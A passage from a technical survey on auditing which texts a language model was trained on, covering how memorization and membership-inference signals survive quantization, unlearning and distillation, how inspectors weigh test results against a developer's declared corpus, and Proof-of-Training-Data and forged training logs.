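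Cooper also objects that the method yields scattered fragments, requires a copy of the book to write the summaries, and costs far more than buying the book. These criticisms concern copyright and matter less to an inspector, who already has the book and wants to know only whether the developer trained on it. Cooper's estimate of at least $11,500 for GPT-4o works out at about $140 per book. An inspector could fine-tune a copy of the model on public-domain prose, count only matches of 50 tokens or more, and run recent books by the same authors through the same steps as a control.

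Even a long match doesn't identify the copy that the developer used. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections, each of about 4 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest matches from each book. About 13% of the matches longer than 150 words were in neither collection, even ignoring case and punctuation. They take this as a sign that developers trained on complete books, and note that 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections. However, the 13% is probably too high. One of their examples, a passage from *Divergent*, counts as absent although a page in the web collection contains it with extra material in the middle.

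### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32, by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of values. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured how much memorized text models can still reproduce afterwards. The test used three Pythia models and a public list of 64-token sequences that each model had memorized from the Pile. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a sequence and passed if greedy decoding produced the other 32 exactly.

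Sasi also measured how much general capability each model lost, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The share of capability kept is the original perplexity divided by the perplexity after quantization. The table shows that share, measured on other text from the Pile, beside the share of recited sequences kept. All figures are percentages of the full-precision result, or of the 16-bit result for the largest model. NF4 and FP4 are standard four-bit formats, and RTN4 is a simple rounding method that Sasi wrote as an independent check.

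| Format | 160M: sequences | 160M: capability | 410M: sequences | 410M: capability | 1B: sequences | 1B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 98.7 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 8-bit | 97.1 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 27.3 | 57.9 | 71.8 | 95.9 |
| 4-bit, RTN4 | – | – | 21.1 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 91.0 |
| 4-bit, FP4 | 23.3 | 57.8 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 55.4 | 91.1 |

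Storing the weights in eight bits barely reduces extraction. At four bits the effect depends heavily on the model, and the billion-weight model still reproduces 72% of what it could before.

Sasi concludes that the share of memorized text that survives grows with model size, which would help an inspector, since commercial models are far larger than these. But the evidence for that trend is only three models, and the middle one kept less than the smallest. The surviving share follows loss of capability more closely than size. The 410M model lost more capability and more memorized text than the 160M model in every four-bit format they share. If large models lose little capability at four bits, as developers intend, they should also keep most of their memorized text, but nobody has confirmed this with Sasi's method on a model of more than a billion weights.

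The other main conclusion is that quantization removes memorized text faster than capability. Sasi measures this as selectivity, the logarithm of the share of memorized sequences kept divided by the logarithm of the share of capability kept. For the billion-weight model in NF4, it is ln 0.718 / ln 0.959, or about 8. But the numerator depends on the length of the suffix, because an exact match requires every token to be right. If each token independently had a 99% chance of surviving quantization, 72% of 32-token suffixes would survive, but only 53% of 64-token ones, so selectivity would double for the same model. The measurements therefore show that exact recitation is fragile, but they don't establish that memories are more fragile than other abilities.

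Partial matches are consistent with this reading. In the 410M model, NF4 cut the average run of correct tokens at the start of the suffix from about 28 to about 12, so many failures began with correct tokens that an exact-match test doesn't count. The full-precision models also reproduced only 76% to 83% of the sequences on their own lists, perhaps because small differences in software or arithmetic can break an exact match.

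### Membership scores after quantization

Most earlier work on quantization and privacy used membership inference. Sasi cites Haque and others, who found that attacks on code models became less effective at lower precision, and *Bits for Privacy* (2025), which reported large reductions for image classifiers. Sasi also cites Li and others (2026), who found that compression can increase leakage under some kinds of access. The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits only the best possible test.

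Quantization can affect extraction and membership inference differently because they depend on different texts. Extraction succeeds on the few passages that a model has memorized extremely well, where the correct token is often so much more probable than any other that a little rounding noise doesn't change which one ranks first. Membership inference usually has to detect ordinary documents, where training lowered the loss by perhaps 0.02 nats per token, and the same noise can hide so small a difference. Quantization can also stop extraction but leave membership inference working, because one wrong token breaks an exact match but hardly affects an average over a thousand tokens.

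Quantizing the billion-weight Pythia model to NF4 raised its loss by 0.042 nats per token, nearly twice the effect of one exposure in the OLMo experiment. An inspector comparing the quantized model with a full-precision reference would therefore find most texts less probable than expected, whether or not they were members. Comparing members with matched non-members removes the part of the shift that all texts share, and quantizing the reference model in the same way may remove more.

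The remaining effect is that quantization affects some texts more than others. If this adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats to each difference between matched documents, the standard deviation in the OLMo experiment would rise from 0.0309 to 0.0431. The number of pairs needed for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate would then rise from 13 to 24. The same noise could make a verdict on one document unreliable, but testing a collection would take only 11 more pairs.

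Quantizing the language model CroissantLLM to four bits lowered the measured AUC for its copyright traps from 0.748 to 0.697. If the trap scores follow bell curves of equal width, an owner would need about 70% more trapped books to reach the same power.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the influence of particular texts without repeating the whole training run. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it targets the texts an inspector may want to test. Because it uses those texts again, it can leave new evidence while removing the old.

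One common unlearning method raises the model's loss on the chosen texts. If the developer raises it too far, the model will assign those texts a lower probability than comparable texts it wasn't trained on. In a one-sided membership test, this would look like strong evidence that the developer had not used them. An inspector who suspects unlearning should therefore also check for membership scores that are abnormally low compared with those of matched non-members. Such scores would need an explanation, but they wouldn't prove that the texts were in the original training data.

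Sasi also cites Zhang and others (2024), a different group from the one that proved the canary guarantee, who found that quantizing a model after unlearning can bring back the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. Rounding plausibly explains this. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and the four-bit format can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the edit disappears. The reversal may be incomplete, because some weights will cross a rounding boundary and keep their edits.

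This can be consistent with Sasi's finding that quantization damages memorized text, because the two results concern different changes to the weights. Pretraining builds up a memory over a long run. Unlearning may then make only small adjustments, which rounding the weights can erase while leaving much of the memory.

An inspector who receives 16-bit weights can look for signs of unlearning by quantizing a copy and repeating the membership test. If the suspect texts become more probable relative to matched non-members, the developer may have tried to make the model forget them. The same check on a similar model that never went through unlearning would show how large a change quantization causes by itself. If the developer delivers only a four-bit model, the inspector can't recover the original weights, though any reversal of the unlearning caused by rounding will already have happened.

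### Surviving signals by alteration

| Alteration | Test | Surviving signal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning StarCoder2 15B on Java code | Greedy extraction of duplicated code | 23.5% of samples, down from 54.9% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, preference training or merging of Pythia models | Correlation with training order | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower in 25 of 29 models | Kuditipudi and colleagues |
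| Full post-training of OLMo 2 1B | Log-likelihood compared with an exact twin | 89% of the average effect | Banaei and colleagues |
| Instruction training of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage by matches of five words or more | 10.5–24.5%, rising to 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami | Liu and colleagues |
| Alignment training of GPT-4o | Longest match with a test book | At most 26 words, rising to 467 after fine-tuning on Murakami | Liu and colleagues |
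| 8-bit storage of Pythia models | Greedy extraction of memorized sequences | 97–99.5% of the original rate | Sasi |
| 4-bit storage (NF4) of Pythia models | Greedy extraction of memorized sequences | 39% of the original rate at 160M, 27% at 410M, 72% at 1B | Sasi |
| 4-bit storage of CroissantLLM | Membership score on copyright traps | AUC of 0.697, down from 0.748 | Meeus and colleagues |
| Unlearning followed by quantization | Tests of the removed knowledge | Some of the knowledge can return | Zhang and others, cited by Sasi |

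## What a distilled student keeps of its teacher's data

A fine-tuned or quantized model still contains weights shaped by the original training data, but a distilled student may not. Its developer can start from a different model and train it only on the teacher's outputs, so the student does not have to process any documents from the teacher's corpus. But those documents influence the teacher's outputs, and some of that influence can carry over to the student.

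### Three ways to copy a teacher

Soft distillation copies the teacher's full probabilities. The developer runs text through both models and adjusts the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher trained on a report about a ferry called the *Marigold*. After the words "a ferry named", it gives "Marigold" a probability of 0.003, where it would have given 0.001 without the report. A student that copies the probabilities at this position copies the difference too, even if its own training text never mentions the ship.

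Hard distillation trains the student on text that the teacher generates. It needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can use it on a competitor's model. A slight preference reaches the student only through sampling, with "Marigold" appearing about three times in a thousand answers instead of once. A memorized passage reaches the student much more easily, because it becomes part of the student's training data if the teacher reproduces it.

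In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. The student therefore learns to match those probabilities only in contexts that occur in its own text.

Generated text may also pass on traits that no reader could find in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and others in which a teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes began to favor cats in their answers. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that such numbers often strengthen the teacher's trait or a related one. But the cat trait came from a prompt, and a single training document usually influences a teacher far less.

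### Membership inferred from unrelated answers

Jagielski and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of what students reveal about their teachers' data. They split four datasets (one of images, one of text and two of tabular records) into separate parts for teacher and student. To adapt LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, they trained many teachers, each on a random selection of the records, and distilled a student from each teacher. For each record, they compared students whose teachers had trained on it with students whose teachers had not.

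On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, as the data-processing inequality suggests. But distillation gave some records almost no protection. Accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the images, by less than 5 points for 5% of the records in one table, and by less than 4 points for 5% of those in the other. The records that were easiest to detect in the teacher also tended to be the easiest in the student.

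To find out how membership information reached the student, the researchers tried to infer membership from only the teacher's answers to the student's training images, without querying any model on the record itself. For each teacher image, they picked the ten student images for which the teacher's answers changed most, on average, when it had trained on that teacher image, and multiplied the ten likelihood ratios. For a photograph of a red parrot, this method was right 73% of the time. Only two of the ten student images showed birds. Most of the others showed different things in similar reds, which the teacher rated as slightly more birdlike if it had trained on the parrot.

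Ten weak clues can together produce a result like this. If each multiplies the odds of membership by 1.1, all ten multiply them by about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability of membership to 72%.

The indirect attack worked well for only a few images. Over the whole image set, it identified about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It required training 4,000 models, and the researchers left out the text dataset because of the computation required. The evidence became stronger when they restored near-duplicates they had earlier removed, so that some student images closely matched teacher images. Teachers and students whose training data comes from the same web pages would have many such matches.

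### Language models with separate data

Zhang and colleagues, who also compared MoPe with plain loss, ran a similar test on language models. They took 11,000 instructions with answers from Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees. They fine-tuned the teachers on a random half and distilled students on the other half by six methods, which variously used full probabilities, generated text and the students' own outputs.

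Depending on the method, the AUC for the teacher's half ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. The signal was much weaker at the low false-positive rates that an accusation requires. At an FPR of 1%, the average TPR over all scores and methods was about 1.6% for students of GPT-2 and 1.8% for students of OPT, another model family. The best score for each teacher identified between 62% and 71% of members at the same FPR. The students' rates were low even though their teachers leaked an unusual amount about membership, having fitted their 5,500 examples very closely, with AUCs of up to 0.98.

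Reversing the KL divergence to KL(q‖p) lowered the AUC. The reversed form barely penalizes a student for dropping a token to which the teacher gives low probability, so a slight preference like the one for "Marigold" can disappear. Training students on more of their own output raised the AUC, from 0.69 to 0.76 for one student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for another. Students trained on text generated by the teacher were among the easiest to test at low false-positive rates, and the researchers suspect this is because the teacher had reproduced parts of its training data.

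The paper's introduction also reports that students memorize 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorizes. The analysis supports a weaker claim, that for 11.35% of samples the student and teacher reproduce the same number of tokens from a 32-token passage. The two numbers can be equal even if neither model completes the passage.

Membership inference also worked poorly on the tasks with the most memorization. Students reproduced the most text on classification and on questions about a supplied passage, where membership scores had AUCs below 0.6. The AUC was close to 0.9 for creative writing and brainstorming. A likely reason is that a model can often produce a short, constrained answer without having trained on it.

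### What students can recite

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured extraction more strictly and at a larger scale. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight Pythia model on a million web passages, then used it to teach a version with 1.4 billion weights. As a baseline, they fine-tuned another copy of the small model on the same passages without a teacher. A passage counted as memorized if a model given a 50-token prefix produced the 50-token suffix under greedy decoding.

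The teacher memorized 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the soft-distilled student 0.07%. The student also had a slightly lower loss on new text than the baseline, so it hadn't simply learned less. Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training target. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the next token a high probability even in passages it predicts poorly. Distillation allows a flatter distribution where the student can't match the teacher's confidence.

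This student trained on the same passages as its teacher, unlike the students in the two earlier studies. The researchers therefore counted a passage as inherited only if both the teacher and the student had memorized it and the baseline had not. For hard distillation, they gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and trained a student on the teacher's continuations.

| Passages the teacher memorized | Number | Also memorized by soft-distilled student | Also memorized by hard-distilled student |
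|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline memorized them too | 1,372 | 676 | 673 |
| Baseline did not | 1,955 | 18 | 50 |

The two students memorized about the same amount overall, but the hard-distilled student, which trained on generated text, inherited 50 teacher-specific passages while the other inherited 18. The researchers report this as a 2.7-fold increase. The 50 passages were still less than 3% of all the teacher-specific passages. Nearly everything either student could recite was text that a small model would also have memorized without a teacher.

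Inherited passages made up 13% of what the student memorized for OLMo 2 and 27% for Qwen 3, compared with about 2.5% for the soft-distilled Pythia student. But the OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 teachers had memorized far more text. The reported rates imply that the OLMo 2 student inherited only about 0.1% of the passages that its teacher alone had memorized, and the Qwen 3 student at most 3%.

*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) also found that distilled students memorized less than students trained by ordinary fine-tuning, though its memorization rates were much higher. The teacher was GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on 10,000 Dolly examples, and the students trained on the same data. The smallest student memorized 33% of the examples under ordinary fine-tuning, 10% when it copied probabilities, 13% when it copied generated text and 6% with the reversed KL divergence.

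Machine translation gave the opposite result. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) trained teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs and students on the teachers' translations of the same sentences. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than baselines trained directly on those translations. The students also scored higher on translation quality, which could explain this small gain.

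That explanation is less convincing for the other finding. Of the translations each model reproduced, Dankers and Raunak counted those it could still produce in full from at most 75% of the source sentence. This rate was 57% higher in the students than in the baselines, even though the teachers had passed on only 18.4% of the original translations word for word. That share is still far larger than the 0.33% of passages the teacher could recite in the Pythia experiment, and the difference probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies.

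### Records that only the teacher receives

A developer can also use documents during distillation without putting them in the student's input. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation in which the teacher receives a problem and a reference answer, while the student receives only the problem. The student writes a solution, and the teacher's probabilities, which depend on the reference answer, guide its training. The study tests whether the developer used a given problem and answer in this process, not what the teacher had trained on earlier.

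The ordinary loss on the reference answer provides almost no evidence of membership, because the student never trains to reproduce that answer. For one student trained on mathematics, its AUC was 0.516. Lu and colleagues instead have the finished student write eight new solutions. For each token, they calculate the gap between the student's log-probability and the highest among eight reference models that they distilled without the record. The gap is positive when the student gives the token a higher probability than every reference model does. Only 7% of tokens had positive gaps, so the score counts those gaps in full and gives negative ones a small weight.

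Suppose five tokens have gaps of 0.50, −0.10, −0.20, −0.15 and −0.25. Their plain average is −0.04, which obscures the one large positive gap. Multiplying the negative gaps by 0.1 raises the average to 0.086.

This raised the AUC for the mathematics student to 0.916. The mean AUC over 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing score for each student. At an FPR of 1%, the method identified between 21% and 74% of members. A version that used only text output had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

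Part of the improvement came from testing new solutions instead of fixed answers, since the best existing scores averaged 0.826 on the same solutions. The method requires the student's starting model, the teacher and the training settings, which an inspector would normally have to get from the developer. When the developer trained with LoRA, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.79.

### Why the results differ

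The studies differ in how much text the teacher trained on and whether the student trained on it too.

| Study | Data under test | Did the student train on it? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Up to 500,000 records per dataset | No | Membership, record by record |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,500 instructions with answers | No | Membership, on average |
| Singh | 10,000 instructions with answers | Yes | Exact recitation |
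| Borkar and colleagues | A million web passages | Yes; openings only in hard distillation | Exact recitation |
| Dankers and Raunak | 12–48 million sentence pairs | Source sentences only | Exact recitation |
| Lu and colleagues | Problems with hidden answers | Problems only | Membership, on average |

A teacher that makes several passes over a small dataset retains more of it, which gives the student more to copy. This is probably the main reason Singh's memorization rates are so much higher than those of Borkar and colleagues. Both still found that distillation cut memorization by roughly half or more in most comparisons.

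When teacher and student share training data, reciting that data doesn't show that the student learned it from the teacher. The baseline in the Pythia experiment corrects for this, but the experiment still can't show what a student learns about text it never processed. Studies that use separate data for the teacher and student test this directly.

Average leakage can also hide differences between records. Jagielski and colleagues found that some records lose almost no exposure through distillation, which can happen even when the student's average leakage is low. An inspector with one suspect document can't tell in advance whether it is one of those records.

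Raising the temperature used in distillation can make training data harder to extract from the student but membership easier to detect. Soft distillation often uses a temperature T, which divides both models' raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together, so 0.97 and 0.03 at T = 1 become 0.85 and 0.15 at T = 2. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced recitation, while Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the TPR for membership about fourfold at an FPR of 0.1%. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight in the student's training, which may preserve small differences between the teacher's probabilities but make the student less reliable at reproducing the exact top choice that recitation needs.

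### What remains untested at pretraining scale

Commercial teachers train on trillions of tokens, most only once or a few times. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) tested 12 released teacher-student pairs on data assumed to be from pretraining. For students of Llama 3.1 8B, attack accuracy was between 49% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Results followed no consistent pattern across the pairs.

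We can learn little about membership from some of the other results. For BERT, an older language model, the loss test was right only 10% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 90% of the time. The members came from books and the non-members from a collection of web instructions published in 2024, so the test was evidently detecting the difference between the two kinds of text.

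Borkar and colleagues also ran a small experiment on pretraining data. They took a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights from late in its training and distilled the 12-billion-weight teacher into it for five epochs. They used about a million passages that came next in the training data, which the teacher had just trained on. The student could recite 0.06% of them, compared with 0.27% for the ordinary Pythia model at the same stage and 1.57% for the teacher. But the student was again trained directly on the passages.

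Nobody has measured whether a single exposure in a teacher's pretraining remains detectable in a student trained on other text. In the OLMo experiment, which had an exact twin for comparison, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect one exposure. If a student kept a tenth of the effect and the noise stayed the same, an inspector would need about 1,200 pairs, plus a reference student distilled from the twin. A student might keep more than a tenth of the effect, or none of it.

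A randomized experiment could settle this, and *The Canary's Echo* (2025) sets out most of the design. A coin flip decides whether a planted record goes into a model's fine-tuning data, the model generates a synthetic dataset, and a tester tries to infer from that dataset alone whether the record was included. The missing step is to train a student on the synthetic text and test the student.

### What a declaration must say about model outputs

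Suppose a developer trains a student only on answers from another company's model and says so in its declaration. An inspector then tests whether the student was trained on a particular novel and gets a strong positive result. Both the result and the declaration can be correct, because the teacher may have trained on the novel and reproduced parts of it in its answers, or passed on a fainter trace of it.

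Whether the student "trained on" the novel then depends on the definition. Cui and colleagues count all of a teacher's training data as the student's. Under that definition, a developer that copied a commercial model would have to declare a corpus it has never seen. Under the narrowest definition, it could list only the generated answers and leave out a book that its model can recite. A developer therefore has to declare whether it used model outputs, and it should name the teachers and describe the method, the prompts and any documents it showed only to the teacher.

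With those details, an inspector can narrow down the explanation. If the developer supplies the generated text, the inspector can search it for the suspect passage. Finding it would show that the student had trained on those words directly. If the passage isn't there, the inspector can run the same test on the teacher. A clear signal in the teacher makes inheritance plausible, though it doesn't rule out direct training as well. The comparison texts have to be absent from both models' training data. Otherwise, a difference between the teacher's data and the comparison texts could look like evidence about the student's data.

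A developer might instead deny using model outputs. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) tested this denial by training 50 models on a teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same 500 questions, then checking which group a suspect model resembled. Scores on single questions had AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.67. Pooling the scores from all 500 questions detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, the strictest level that 50 comparison models allow. Rewording the teacher's reasoning weakened the signal, but a smaller trial still detected distillation at the 0.05 level.

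The test assumes that the inspector has questions used in the distillation and knows how the developer trained the suspect model. Its innocent models learned only from reference answers. An innocent model that learned from a different teacher's reasoning might resemble the accused teacher more closely, which would raise the false-positive rate.

Comparing several possible teachers addresses that problem. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) scores each candidate's answers under the student, using another model as a reference. In a controlled example, it clearly identified the teacher of a Qwen 2.5 student, even with prompts that the developer had not used in training. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) used only the student's text. It found that shared word sequences were unreliable evidence of the teacher, but that students copied their teachers'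 preferred part-of-speech patterns. Its method also assumes that the true teacher is among the candidates.

An inspector who has specific generated answers can test directly whether a student was trained on them. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to draw candidate texts out of a model. On students trained for one pass over another model's reasoning, it reached an AUC of 0.970 when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and 0.869 when it was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Member and non-member texts answered the same problems, so a difference in topic cannot explain the result. However, the member texts made up all of the student's own training data, and they would probably be harder to detect in a larger mixture.

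## Deciding whether a declared corpus is true

Dataset inference produces a p-value for one collection, but an inspector has to decide whether a declaration is true. As with single documents, how much a result should change the inspector's judgment depends partly on how likely it already seemed that the developer had used the data.

### A dataset the developer declared

Developers seldom have a reason to name data they didn't use, so an inspector might start out 90% sure that a declared dataset went into training. Suppose the inspector's test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 such datasets, developers would have used 900. The test would flag 720 of those and 5 of the 100 unused ones, so a positive result raises the probability of use from 90% to 99.3%. A negative result lowers it only to 65%, because developers would have used 180 of the 275 unflagged datasets.

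At 99% power, the test would miss only 9 of the 900, and a negative result would lower the probability to 9%. A negative result can therefore contradict a declaration, but only if the inspector knows the test is powerful on this model.

Published figures can't establish the test's power on a particular model, because the amount of signal that survives fine-tuning or quantization varies from model to model. The inspector has to measure power on the finished model, using texts known to be in its training data, so that their signal has gone through the same alterations as that of the declared texts. If the test detects 45 out of 50 known collections, the inspector can be 95% confident that its power is at least 80%. That figure applies to the declared data only if the declared data resembles the known collections in type, number of copies and place in training.

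Such texts are hard to obtain. The developer could add some under supervision before training, or an owner may have planted canaries. Long passages that the model can reproduce verbatim are also certain to be members, but they make the test look more powerful than it is, because they usually appeared many times in training. Positive results on related models can also help, as they did with the mislabeled Pythia model.

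### A dataset the developer left out

For an undeclared archive that the developer might have used, the inspector might start with a 10% probability of use. Across 1,000 such archives, the same test would produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of use to 64%, and a negative one would lower it to about 2%. More than a third of accusations based on a positive result would be wrong. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% at the same power would raise the 64% to 90%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise it to 99%.

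All of this assumes that the stated false-positive rate is correct. In the OLMo experiment, the actual rate was nearly 100% when the comparison texts came from a different source, so a positive result was practically no evidence that the model had been trained on the texts being tested.

An inspector who tests 1,000 collections that the developer never used, at a false-positive rate of 5%, should expect about 50 false alarms. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. A collection then needs a p-value of at most 0.00005 to be flagged, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. By the formula for matched pairs, keeping 80% power at that threshold raises the number of pairs needed per collection from 13 to about 45 if the reference model is an exact twin, and from 85 to about 310 if it is the published checkpoint. A test based on ranking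 would need at least 19,999 comparison texts or strings to reach that threshold.

Testing in two stages takes less work. Suppose the developer used 10 of the 1,000 collections. A first scan with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8 of them and about 50 unused collections. The inspector then retests those 58 with fresh texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the power is again 80%, about six of the used collections remain, with only a 5% chance that any unused one remains. But fresh texts correct only for chance errors. A collection that scored high because its comparison texts were unsuitable will score high again, so the second stage needs new comparison texts too.

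The inspector can therefore detect a dataset they can name, given enough of its texts and a good comparison set. A confirmed positive may also show that the declaration is incomplete, but the inspector first has to rule out that the text reached the model through copies in a declared source or through a teacher model's outputs.

### Nothing else

Finding one undeclared dataset refutes a developer's claim that its declared corpus is complete, but negative results can't prove the claim, because the developer may have used data that nobody tested for. Random sampling can limit how much undeclared data a catalog might contain. Suppose an inspector draws 300 collections at random from a catalog of 10,000, and a test with 80% power flags none of them. If the developer had used 125 of the 10,000, the test would flag none of the sample only about 5% of the time, so the inspector can say with 95%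 confidence that the developer used fewer than 125. Those collections could still hold a great deal of text. The calculation also doesn't cover anything outside the catalog, such as private messages, unpublished books or another model's answers. To check completeness, the inspector needs records of the training run.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues define a Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector that particular data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer hands over a training transcript containing the data, code, settings, and checkpoints saved during training. The transcript must be faithful, meaning that training on the declared data would produce those checkpoints. It must also be unique, meaning that the developer could not find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through genuine training.

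The inspector can't settle either point from the final weights alone. A developer could, for example, claim that the run started at the final weights and barely changed them. The inspector needs checkpoints to follow how the weights changed, and rules about how a run may start in order to exclude invented histories.

**The memorization delta.** Let M(d, Wᵢ) be the memorization of text d at checkpoint Wᵢ, which is the validation loss minus the loss on d. The memorization delta is the increase in M from one checkpoint to the next:

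Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the validation loss falls from 3.10 to 3.08 between two checkpoints, while the loss on a text used in that segment of training falls from 3.20 to 3.05. M, the validation loss minus the loss on the text, rises from −0.10 to 0.03, so the delta is 0.13. The delta should be close to zero for a text that the developer did not use in that segment. The earlier checkpoint serves as a reference model, and an unusually good one because it comes from the same run.

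**Data secretly left out.** A developer might declare a segment of data but skip part of it. To limit how much, the inspector finds the value that separates the lowest 10% of the validation texts' deltas from the rest. Texts that the developer really used seldom fall below that value, whereas skipped texts behave like validation texts, so about 10% of them do. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, the share F of declared texts below the value must be at least 0.1κ. Therefore

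κ ≤ F / 0.1.

If 1% of the declared texts fall below the value, the developer skipped at most 10% of the segment. If 5.5% do, the limit is 55%. A high limit doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, so the inspector should re-run that segment.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint after each of 18 segments. They skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and scored only 1% of the data. The limit consistently separated segments with no skipped data from the others, even when only 5% was skipped. It was also tight for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for one with 70 million.

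The researchers also tested transcripts that joined two separate runs or contained made-up checkpoints. At the join, the weights jumped and memorization of earlier segments ended abruptly. The made-up checkpoints showed no peak in memorization of the data supposedly just used for training. The memorization test missed undeclared additions, but the researchers detected them by re-running the affected segment and comparing the resulting weights with the reported ones.

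The memorization tests compute losses on four sets of texts, each 1% of the size of the training data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step, so the tests use about 1.3% of the compute for the original run (4 × 0.01 × 1/3). Re-running segments of the training takes far more. If the developer altered one of 18 segments and the inspector re-runs two at random, the inspector uses 11% of the original compute for an 11% chance of catching the alteration. An unusually large change in the weights can point to the altered segment, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss modest additions to a few segments.

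To make the transcript unique, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of the dataset, which changes unpredictably if even one character of the data changes. The hash and a small number that the developer picks together determine the initial weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose either directly. Swapping a single document later would give different initial weights and an unrelated order, neither of which would fit the checkpoints.

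The inspector can test the order by counting how many texts sampled from the latest segment have deltas above the median for training texts. If the order is true, more than half should. If it is wrong, each text has a 50% chance of exceeding the median, so 70 out of 100 doing so gives a p-value of about 0.00004.

The same scheme helps with the hardest part of ordinary dataset inference, which is finding non-members from the same source as the training data. The developer leaves the last texts in the hashed order out of training and uses them for validation. Because the order is random, these texts come from exactly the same source as the training data, and neither side chose them.

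Choi and colleagues note that permuting a network's initial weights before training simply permutes the final ones. A developer could therefore permute every checkpoint in the transcript and the re-runs would still succeed, but the initial weights would no longer match the hash. The developer should also supply the original weights so that the inspector can check that the permuted model is equivalent.

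The scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for current models, because the developer can't hash data that the model hasn't generated yet. The inspector also needs similar hardware and has to see confidential data and code, perhaps on an isolated computer that both sides trust.

### Could other data have produced the same weights?

Even a correct positive result may not end a dispute. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) argue that a developer can respond with a training log that omits the disputed record but still leads to almost the same weights, because different batches of data can produce nearly identical updates. They constructed such logs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They could not do so for outliers, which are records unlike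 the rest of the data.

Such a log shows that the weights are compatible with a dataset that lacks the record, but not that an honest run on that dataset would probably have produced them, because the developer built the log afterwards using the real run as a guide. A log written later also can't change the false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues proved for random canaries, which are outliers by design. The denial is stronger for an ordinary document, because the inspector's false-positive rate was already uncertain.

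The alternative log also has to pass inspection. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, used four networks with up to 5.7 million weights to compare the errors in forged logs with the small differences that arise from honestly repeating a training step. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest difference from honest repetition in two common number formats, and at least 100 times in a third, bfloat16.

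Their results are less reassuring for a single document. When the forger replaced one record in a batch of 100 under bfloat16, the number format usually used to train large language models, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise in honest training. But the forger has to succeed every time the record appears, and the error varied widely during training.

The inspector also has to decide how much error to accept. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and others would accept none, arguing that the same software on the same hardware gives identical results. Suliman and colleagues reply that the original hardware is often unavailable. In one of their tests, repeating a step on the same type of processor gave differences of about 10⁻⁸, but an honest run from another type could differ by 10⁻⁶, so a limit of 10⁻⁸ would have wrongly rejected it.

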